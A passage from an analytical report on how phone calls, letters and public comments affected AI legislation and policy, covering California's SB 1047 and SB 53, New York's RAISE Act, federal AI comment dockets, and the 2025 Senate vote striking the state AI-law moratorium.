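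Opponents could also cite members of Congress from Newsom's own party. Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, noting that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter and a statement by Representative Ro Khanna in its veto request. The California Chamber of Commerce ended its letter with former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's view that the bill was "well-intentioned but ill-informed". If legislators use outsiders' opinions as political cover for what they already want to do, a governor can too, and few people could give a Democratic governor better cover than Pelosi.

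Paid lobbying went on throughout. OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state from January through June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum also covered dozens of other policies, so it is only an upper limit on what the two spent on SB 1047 in those months.

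### Letters that changed the text

Some proposals from letters ended up in the bill. In April 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quoted a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute wanted either a new state division or accredited outside auditors to check developers' compliance. Committee staff agreed that outside audits might be critical. By June the draft before the Assembly committee required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor, starting in 2028.

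Staff did not agree with every letter. Chamber of Progress had called the threats imaginary, and staff responded in the same analysis with statements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, who supported the bill. Staff might also have thought of audits without the institute's help. Still, this is much closer to evidence of influence than a tally of calls, because the institute asked for a specific change and a version of it appeared within weeks.

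Companies also got the bill changed. Wiener adopted several amendments that the AI developer Anthropic had suggested, and the company then became more supportive, Fortune reported. The August amendments removed the proposed new state division, and Wiener also changed the perjury provision he had defended in July. The Chamber of Commerce dismissed such changes as marginal.

Supporters made most of their recorded calls after it was too late to amend the bill. By September, callers could only ask the governor to sign or veto it. Wiener complained after the veto that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to act on them.

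### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, that it could hold back innovation, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

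The Chamber of Commerce had made most of these points in a letter three weeks earlier. It faulted the bill for equating a model's size with its risk and for regulating the technology instead of its uses. The open letter had asked for regulation grounded in evidence. But Newsom left out much of what had angered opponents most, including developers' liability for misuse by others, the effect on open-source models, the shutdown requirement and the identity checks on cloud customers. He also disagreed with the Chamber's claim that the federal government should handle these matters, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

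The sponsors' phone script had callers ask Newsom to make the companies building the biggest models test them for safety, on the grounds that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. Newsom agreed in part, writing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that "Safety protocols must be adopted." But he rejected the focus on the biggest models, which was central to the callers' request.

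The Chamber may have taken its argument from Newsom rather than persuaded him. Its letter quoted his own warning, at a UC Berkeley symposium earlier that year, about the danger of overregulating and chasing "a shiny object". Lobbyists choose arguments that they expect the reader to like. The Berkeley remark suggests that Newsom was already leaning against a bill like this one before the September campaign.

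The message does not mention calls, letters or petitions from either side. This is weak evidence about whether they influenced the decision, since a governor who had given in to pressure would be unlikely to admit it.

### Whether the calls achieved anything

Newsom vetoed the bill despite supporters' calls to sign it. Unless the calls made him less willing to sign, he would have vetoed it without them too, so they did not affect the outcome. The effect of the opponents' letters is harder to judge, because he did what they asked but might have done it anyway.

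In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the veto to the "deep pocketed tech industry". That could be right, but the evidence is also consistent with a governor who had his own doubts about the bill and whose state, by his count, is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies.

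A better argument that the calls mattered is that Newsom kept pursuing the issue after vetoing the bill. He asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on guardrails for advanced AI, and he promised to work with the legislature on a new approach. Days before the veto, he had remarked that the bill had "created its own weather system" of interest, the Los Angeles Times reported. On this account, public pressure was too weak to win his signature but made it awkward for him to veto the bill without promising further action.

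The calls were a small part of the political pressure on Newsom over SB 1047. The sponsors' list of supporters included more than 70 academic researchers, 120 employees of leading AI companies, 180 artists and several large unions. Both chambers had passed the bill by wide margins. Newsom had also ordered state agencies to study the risks of AI in September 2023, a year before the calls, so he had already turned to expert study. The Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had offered him an alternative to signing it, writing that it would support an executive order or a bill the following year that built on federal safety standards.

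The breadth of support for SB 1047 probably helped produce the working group. It is much less likely that Newsom would not have formed the group without the 4,000 callers, if all the other supporters had still spoken up.

### From the working group to SB 53

The working group published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. It received just over 60, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Academia, industry and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them, so at most a quarter, or about 15, could have come from anyone else, including members of the public with no professional stake.

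Even so, the final report of June 2025 lists changes made after this feedback and further review. It includes stronger criticism of rules that rely only on the computing power used in training, and adds whistleblower protections for people who are not employees. Sixty detailed comments thus had more documented effect than 4,000 calls had. The number of messages probably mattered less than the fact that the comments were requested while the report could still be revised.

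Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 contributed to the report. Bengio reviewed the draft, as did Ion Stoica, the first signatory of the open letter urging a veto. Joseph Gonzalez, the second signatory, was a senior adviser. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but they recommended more transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

Wiener built SB 53 on those recommendations. According to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, the bill requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute. Unlike SB 1047, it adds no liability for harm that AI systems cause. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

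The Senate's unanimous 37–0 vote, which supporters sometimes cite as a sign that politics had shifted, was on an earlier version of SB 53. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed the bill that July, its listed subjects were still CalCompute and whistleblowers, and Wiener had not yet expanded it into a transparency law. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) records that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill at that stage unless Wiener amended it.

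There seems to be no count of calls or petition signatures for SB 53 comparable to the one for SB 1047. While SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, Wiener's office circulated endorsements from researchers, founders and nonprofit leaders but no tally of callers. Many calls may have gone unreported. Newsom signed SB 53, which had no documented callers, after vetoing SB 1047, which had thousands. The text had changed, and now followed the advice of experts he had picked himself and left out the provisions that the industry disliked most.

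### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act offers a more precise test, because many people who contacted Governor Kathy Hochul asked her both to sign the bill and not to change it. The legislature had passed it in June 2025. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it the following year, a bargain known as a chapter amendment. Berman and Oberfield (2025) observed in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul has actively used these deals in place of vetoes.

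The best documented contact is a December 12 letter from New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), urged Hochul to sign the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. More than 150 parents signed, according to a news report quoted in the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025). A petition, *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, gave people a ready-made letter to send to the governor, but there seems to be no public count of how many did.

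No one appears to have counted the calls. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, an online appeal from December 2025, describes one made by its writer, a New Yorker. Given the choice of speaking to an agent or recording a message, the writer left a message asking Hochul to keep the provisions that went beyond SB 53. After about 20 hours of research, the writer still had no idea whether a handful of such messages would matter.

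Others had more direct access to Hochul. In October the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, had hosted a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her, according to the same appeal, and the president of a technology industry association had asked her to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal then replaced the bill with text nearly identical to SB 53. The sponsors won some provisions back before she signed the bill on December 19.

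| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June | RAISE Act as agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Depends on computing power and revenue | Depends on computing cost | Depends on revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | A confirmed incident | Also a belief that a threat is imminent | Also a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
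| Releasing a dangerous model | No ban, but developers must follow their own safety plan | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the safety plan must include a warning |

The parents had asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged, but she signed it with changes. Of the stricter provisions callers wanted, the law kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. It is unclear whether the calls helped keep the deadline, because Bores and his Senate counterpart, Andrew Gounardes, had been bargaining for it directly. Hochul may also have opened with the 15-day limit because she expected to give it up, so her concession does not show that anyone changed her mind about the final terms.

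On December 8, before the parents' letter, a prediction market put the chance of the bill becoming law at 80 percent. If that estimate was about right, later contact could have raised the chance by at most 20 percentage points. This limit is rough, because traders may have already allowed for some last-minute pressure. The market price also doesn't show whether contact affected the amendments, because the market would have paid out even on a weakened law.

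Hochul had reasons to sign the RAISE Act even without a letter from parents. President Trump had just issued an executive order against state AI laws, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted, and she presented the act as protection that the federal government would not provide. That position could appeal to a Democratic governor up for reelection in 2026.

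SB 1047, the only one of the three bills to be vetoed, also had the most recorded calls to the governor. This is more likely because campaigners count their calls most carefully when they expect a close decision than because calling a governor does harm. SB 1047's supporters needed to change a doubtful governor's mind, whereas the governors who signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act had already shaped the text of those bills before they became law.

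## Public comments to federal agencies on AI, 2023 to 2025

Public comments to federal agencies are easier to study than phone calls because agencies post most of them online, often with the writer's name. Nobody can go back and check the calls that supporters of SB 1047 made to Governor Newsom, for example. At the federal level, public comments are the only channel in which outsiders can see both how many people wrote about AI and what they said.

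These comments matter to legislation because agencies advise Congress and sometimes help it write bills. Shira Perlmutter, director of the U.S. Copyright Office, told four members of Congress that the office's AI inquiry was meant to help them make policy, and that her staff had already given technical help on several draft bills (U.S. Copyright Office, *USCO Letter on AI and Copyright Initiative Update*, 2024). In July 2024, the office recommended a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas, which are realistic fakes of a person's voice or appearance (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2024). Senators introduced such a bill, the NO FAKES Act, on the same day (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas*, 2024). The report gave the sponsors an official recommendation to cite, though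 it can't have prompted a bill introduced that day. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a later version in June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026).

Federal agencies opened four main dockets on AI between 2023 and early 2025. None of them concerned a proposed rule, so the agencies had no legal duty to respond to the comments.

| Docket | Opened | Comments | Who commented |
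|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, AI accountability | April 2023 | Over 1,440 | About 1,250 individuals and 175 institutions |
| Copyright Office, AI and copyright | August 2023 | Over 10,000 | Mostly short comments; 583 had a detailed attachment |
| NTIA, open model weights | February 2024 | 332 | About 74 percent individuals |
| White House, AI Action Plan | February 2025 | 10,068 | Over 9,000 individuals and 755 organizations |

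### AI accountability, 2023

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on technology, asked 34 questions about how to hold AI companies accountable. Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023) put the total at roughly 1,447 that June. NTIA's final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), counts "over 1,440 unique comments". Industry sent about 48 percent of the 175 comments from institutions, advocacy groups 37 percent and research organizations 15 percent.

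An NTIA employee read every comment, but the agency did not act on all of them. Many people wrote about copyright, for example, and NTIA left that subject to the Copyright Office and the patent office.

NTIA recommended independent audits of AI systems. In a summary of the comments, NTIA (2024) wrote that most of the widely shared views agreed with its recommendations. NTIA had specifically asked which policies would support audits, assessments and certifications, which makes this agreement less significant. Roll Call's news article *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) attributed the comments to companies and advocacy groups, although about seven in eight came from individuals.

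### AI and copyright, 2023

The Copyright Office asked the public about training AI on copyrighted work, copyright in AI output, liability for infringement and imitations of artists. It received comments from every state and 66 other countries. Commenters included award-winning authors, fan-fiction writers, technology companies and a class of middle school students.

IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI* (2025) used a language model to sort 10,371 of these comments, and people reviewed the results. Of these, 9,788 had no detailed attachment and were often only a few sentences long. The model rated 91.1 percent of them negative about AI, compared with 51.8 percent of the 583 comments with detailed attachments. The article calls this second group "expert" and more meaningful, though attaching a document doesn't make someone an expert. Opinion within the group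 also varied widely by type of commenter: 75 percent of content creators were negative, but only 21.4 percent of technology companies were. Some of the gap between short and long comments may reflect which commenters have staff to write long ones.

The article also overstates support for the companies' main legal defense, that training on copyrighted work is fair use and needs no permission. Only 242 of the longer comments addressed this defense, and 39 percent of those rejected it. The article takes this as broad support, but some of the other 61 percent may have been neutral.

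Fewer than one in ten comments to the U.S. Copyright Office mentioned digital replicas. Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report* puts the number at nearly 1,000. The office still made digital replicas the subject of its first report, so it evidently did not choose that subject based on the volume of comments.

### Open model weights, 2024

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who has them can run the model and modify it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of releasing them. NTIA, an agency within the department, took comments for five weeks and received 332, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*.

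In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) counted 326 comments to NTIA after removing duplicates. Individuals sent 241 of them, 81 anonymously. Firms sent 30, research organizations 25, nonprofits 17 and trade associations 9. NTIA had asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most people answered only one or two. A few sent tweets or artwork.

Most commenters favored open models, though many also listed risks. In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them (NTIA 2024), which is close to what most commenters wanted. But Aaronson found that the final report barely referred to the comments, and NTIA canceled a planned discussion with her about how it had used them. The only acknowledgment she found was a speech by the agency's head, Alan Davidson, who said NTIA had learned to compare open models' risks with those that already existed.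 He gave the speech six days before the comment period closed, so the lesson may have come from early comments or from another source.

The public may not have agreed with the commenters. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47 percent opposed it. The word "powerful" may have made some respondents more wary, but the gap is large enough to show that treating a docket as a poll is risky. People who build or use open models had more reason to write to NTIA than people with a vague worry about them.

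### What people asked of the AI Action Plan

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in his first week back in office, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited comments from February 6 to March 15, 2025. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments in late March. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, published the official collection of 10,068 after staff removed duplicate and non-responsive submissions. NITRD doesn't say how many they removed, so more people may have written in.

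The International Association of Privacy Professionals counted about 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, associations and academics. Individuals sent more than 9,000, and nearly all of them objected to AI developers training models on copyrighted work.

Such agreement suggests that someone was organizing them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two near-identical comments, probably from this docket. One is from an animation artist and the other is from the owner of a small business that serves entertainment companies. Both writers call themselves everyday Americans and accuse OpenAI and Google of seeking special exceptions to copyright law. A check for exact copies would miss such a pair, so even the official total is not a count of people who wrote independently.

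Organizations made a wider range of requests. Carnegie Mellon University wanted schools to teach AI across subjects, while Amazon and Google emphasized retraining workers. Companies and researchers promoted open-source AI, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). Many organizations supported the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* found that public, private and nonprofit commenters generally urged the White House to put risk management and human rights first. Mintz identified copyright and preemption of state AI laws as points of dispute.

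IAPP compared the organizations' requests with the plan that the White House released on July 23.

| Request | Main supporters | Plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Universities, Amazon, Google and others | Agrees, citing earlier executive orders |
| More energy and data centers | Many organizations | Agrees, and goes further by cutting environmental rules |
| Support for open-source AI | Companies and researchers | Agrees |
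| Keep NIST's risk framework | Many organizations | Keeps it, minus references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| Protection from training on copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals, many organizations | Silent |
| National privacy law | Many organizations | Silent |
| Guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organizations | Almost nothing beyond NIST's work |

IAPP doesn't divide these requests by type of organization, so its comparison can't show whether companies did better than campaign groups. It does show that the White House added its own priorities. Few organizations had written about "woke AI", but the White House made it a major concern in the plan. It also told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some discretionary funds, three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on such rules.

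### What a match between comments and a plan can prove

The White House had announced its direction before anyone commented, so the comments may not explain why organizations appeared to get much of what they wanted and individuals got nothing. The request for comments, published in the Federal Register (2025), stated that the plan would enhance America's AI dominance and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering innovation. Companies could fit their proposals to those goals. Also, 755 organizations each offered several ideas, so almost any plan would have matched some of them.

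A match is evidence of influence only if it would have been less likely without the comments. Suppose the White House had a 95 percent chance of backing data centers without any comments and a 99 percent chance if it listened to them. Finding data centers in the plan would then multiply the odds that it had listened by only

0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04

A specific and unusual proposal in the plan would be much better evidence that the comments had an effect. If it had a 2 percent chance of appearing without the comments and a 20 percent chance with them, the same calculation would give a factor of 10. The Future of Life Institute's request for outside auditors in SB 1047 was closer to this kind of evidence. IAPP's comparison does not trace any proposal from a single comment into the plan.

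The plan does not mention copyright, which is harder to interpret. Thousands of people asked for protection and did not get it. Other commenters wanted the government to treat training as fair use, and Trump took a similar view in his speech announcing the plan, but the plan left that out too. Perhaps the individuals' comments helped keep it out, or perhaps OSTP preferred to leave a contested question to the courts.

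The comments may also stay in use longer than the plan. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), the government will consider them again when it updates its national strategy for AI research.

### Who supplies evidence to agencies

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* is the broadest study of AI dockets so far. Tran and colleagues, at the University of Washington, searched the Federal Register for AI terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These had drawn 13,698 comments, which the researchers cut to 2,664:

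13,698 − 10,452 shorter than two pages − 582 others = 2,664

The 582 included supplementary material, files without readable text and copies from mass comment campaigns. Tran and colleagues removed the copies because they contained no new evidence and because earlier research had found that such campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. Their software flagged comments in the same docket whose text was more than 90 percent similar.

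The length limit removed 76 percent of all the comments, whereas the rule on campaigns removed at most about 4 percent. Most campaign messages were presumably removed for being too short before the check for duplicates. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the short comments. The study therefore mainly covers long comments from organizations, and it excludes a citizen's three-paragraph comment even if it made a good point.

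It can't cover all the big dockets in full either, because the copyright and Action Plan dockets together hold more than 20,000 comments and the researchers started with only 13,698. They downloaded comments from NITRD, so the copyright docket is probably the one that is missing or incomplete.

Tran and colleagues then used a language model to extract citations from each comment. They sorted 26,540 citations into four types: 54 percent were to websites, 20 percent to research articles, 19 percent to government documents and 6 percent to legal sources. They compared commenters after adjusting for the length of each comment, since longer comments tend to cite more.

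| Type of commenter | Citations compared with businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. About 42 percent of citations to research were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed. All types of commenter cited preprints at similar rates once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

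Companies did not overwhelm regulators with technical information in these comments, a possibility the study was partly designed to test. Heavy self-citation was also concentrated in particular organizations rather than in industry. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55 percent of all self-citations.

The title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished "issue advocates", who try to narrow a policymaker's choices, from "honest brokers", who try to widen them. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source. This goes well beyond the data, because a group can cite many kinds of source that all support its own position. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment endorsed or how it used its citations.

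They also could not tell what agencies did with this evidence, because many of the dockets had not resulted in regulation. For evidence from other agencies, Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. They also cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, and Love argues that they do so to build a record they can defend in court. A citizen's comment quoted in an agency's report on AI therefore may not have changed anything.

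### Consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared NTIA's open-weights inquiry with consultations in two other countries. They asked how each government publicized its consultation, what it told people beforehand, who responded and whether it showed that it had used the responses.

Australia's industry department opened a consultation on responsible AI in June 2023. Over two months it held roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants, and received 510 written submissions. Of the 447 it published, individuals sent 36 percent and firms 24 percent. The consultation overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, a scandal over unlawful automated demands for welfare repayments. This overlap may have made people more willing to respond.

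In early 2024, Colombia's science ministry accepted comments on its AI roadmap for just over a week. It advertised the consultation on its website and social media but did not attach the draft, which one respondent had trouble finding. The ministry got 73 replies, 42 of them from academics.

Australia received about 19 submissions per million residents, Colombia 1.4 and the United States about 1. Aaronson and Moreno criticize all three for hearing from less than 1 percent of their people, an unrealistic standard that would have required more than 3 million Americans to answer a technical inquiry about model weights. They also chose the smallest of the four American dockets. The copyright inquiry drew about 30 times as many comments, still only about 30 per million residents.

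Their evidence on what governments did with the comments is more useful. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said citizens' input had improved the roadmap, but it kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry did not mark any changes. Australia published an interim response in January 2024 that discussed particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group on AI guardrails in response to calls for specialist oversight.

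Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems too harsh for Australia, since they report that its government linked a request in the submissions to a later action. However, the expert group was only advisory and operated only until September 2024. The study also measures what governments documented, which may differ from what they used. NTIA published little about its comments but reached a conclusion that most commenters shared. Colombia thanked its citizens and apparently changed almost nothing.

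### Whether the number of comments matters

Tran and colleagues relied on *Lost in the Flood?*, a 2022 study by Steven Balla and three colleagues, when they removed campaign messages. The study found that mass comment campaigns have little measurable influence on the final text of federal rules. This is plausible, since an agency has to answer each point only once, however many people make it.

The finding may not fully apply to AI, because Balla and colleagues studied formal rules and the four AI dockets were requests for views. Agencies had no rule to justify to a judge, so they may have been freer to respond to political pressure. Also, if comments affected which subjects an agency took up, that effect would not appear in the text of a rule.

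Other researchers give more weight to the number of comments. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others showing that agencies respond to volume as well as content, and that businesses have disproportionate influence. The two views could both be right if officials pay attention to how many separate organizations take a position but discount copies from a single campaign.

Politicians can also take the volume of comments as a sign that people care about a subject, even if it gives them little guidance on what to do. Perlmutter used it this way when she reported the size and reach of the copyright docket to Congress. In a White House press release (2025), OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, said that the "huge volume" of Action Plan comments reflected Americans' deep interest in AI and showed how important the plan was. The release listed chip manufacturing, supply chains,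 model development, workforce training and scientific research as subjects of the comments, but did not mention copyright, the subject of nearly all the comments from individuals.

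## The Senate vote of July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws

Early on July 1, 2025, three weeks before the White House published its AI Action Plan, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium had seemed to have enough votes to survive. Opponents had spent about six weeks collecting signatures and urging people to call their senators, and the audience of a right-wing talk show joined in on the day before the vote. The case that calls influenced the outcome is stronger here than for SB 1047, because the callers got the result they wanted and the moratorium lost its support while they were calling. But governors, attorneys general, children's groups and musicians were pressing the same senators at the same time.

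### From a ban to a condition on federal money

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, under Representative Brett Guthrie, then added a ten-year moratorium to the budget bill.

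The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote. Some Republicans who voted for it had not noticed the ban on state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote on June 3 that she would have voted no if she had known about the ban. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill. Guthrie later admitted that he had not done enough to explain the ban to fellow Republicans.

Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if each provision directly affects the budget. The House's plain ban on state AI laws did not meet that requirement, so Cruz turned it into a condition on federal money (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The first Senate draft, which FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 13 2025* (2025) dates to June 5, would have withheld broadband funding from states that regulated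 AI.

A later version offered states a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure if they agreed not to regulate AI for ten years. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole still put $42 billion of broadband money at risk. The Hill reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions meet the reconciliation rules, decided that the clause could stay in the bill.

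The clause's effect depended on whether the disputed loophole put $42 billion at stake or only $500 million. Divided equally among the states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, which California or New York could easily give up to keep its AI laws, so the clause would have been a mild incentive. The $42 billion comes to $840 million each, which few states could refuse, so the clause would have been close to a national ban.

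### Opposition before the last weekend

Several Republican senators objected early. By June 12, Rand Paul of Kentucky had joined Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee in opposing the House's ban, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). On June 18, Blackburn and Cantwell argued against it alongside their states' attorneys general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). The Texas Tribune also named Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the most ardent opponents.

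On June 25 Blackburn, Hawley and Paul asked the majority leader, John Thune, to drop the provision. PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025) added that Jim Banks of Indiana was "torn" and John Curtis of Utah undecided. John Cornyn of Texas worried about the effect on his state's new AI law. Thune still expected some version of the moratorium to survive.

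On June 27, 17 Republican governors wrote to Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson that the moratorium threatened to undo their states' work against the misuse of AI. *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (Axios, 2025) lists the governor of Tennessee among the signatories. Sixteen of the 17 states had two Republican senators (Georgia had two Democrats), so 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans had a governor of their own party on record against the moratorium before the final weekend.

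Attorneys general from both parties also objected. Blackburn counted 37, while Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, says 40. The two counts may refer to different letters. In addition, 260 state legislators signed a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, helped organize.

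In a poll published by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Americans opposed the moratorium by three to one, and Trump voters by two to one. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported that more than four in five voters agreed with a statement that Washington "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." That wording encourages agreement, so the first poll is probably the better measure of public opinion.

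The moratorium also had powerful supporters. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, backed it publicly. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that American Edge, a group Meta has funded, was spending at least $1 million on advertisements in support. The American Innovators Network, a pro-technology group, told The Texas Tribune that it was using targeted emails, calls and texts. Senators therefore heard from organized campaigns on both sides, though nobody has published a count for the supporters.

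### A five-year deal that lasted a day

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker moratorium that would last five years instead of ten and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. Blackburn gave up her plan to have the provision removed, according to Axios' *Blackburn Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). She had earlier proposed a pause of only two years, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Transformer's newsletter article *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she made the deal partly to help her Kids Online Safety Act, which Cruz's committee could advance or block.

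The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Many of the laws in question were written to deal with AI, so they burden it by design. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, published an analysis that night showing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday, June 30, a coalition of over 130 organizations made the same argument in a letter to Senate leaders.

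The coalition cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example. The state passed it in 2024, with strong support from Nashville's music industry, to stop people using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. A law aimed at AI voice cloning burdens AI more than anything else. A court might still have decided that this burden was not "undue", but only after Tennessee had defended the law.

*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (Nguyen, 2025), published in The Verge, reconstructs the last day. The account includes Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide who hosts the talk show *War Room*, and Mike Davis, a lawyer and conservative activist who heads the Article III Project. Davis thought the compromise was worse than the original ban.

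| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | Davis phones Bannon and asks for the first hour of *War Room* |
| Later that morning | Bannon speaks to Blackburn by phone after Davis leaves the air |
| 2 p.m. | A technology lobbyist tells The Verge that Blackburn will apparently try to remove the provision |
| About 6 p.m. | Bannon announces on air that Blackburn has abandoned the deal |
| 8 p.m. | Blackburn confirms it |
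| 9 p.m. | Blackburn files an amendment to remove the provision, with Cantwell as cosponsor |
| By about 10 p.m. | Senator Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, joins them |
| Tuesday, after 4 a.m. | The Senate adopts the amendment, 99–1 |

### The 9,000 contacts

Davis told Nguyen afterward that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators." His organization supplied both numbers, and the Senate has published nothing to check them against. Spread evenly, they come to

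9,000 ÷ 100 = 90 contacts per senator

The even spread is a simplifying assumption. If *War Room* listeners contacted only the 53 Republicans, the average would be 170 per senator. Tennessee has about 2 percent of the country's population, so Blackburn's proportional share of the contacts would have been roughly 95. She could have received many more, since she was at the center of the story that day.

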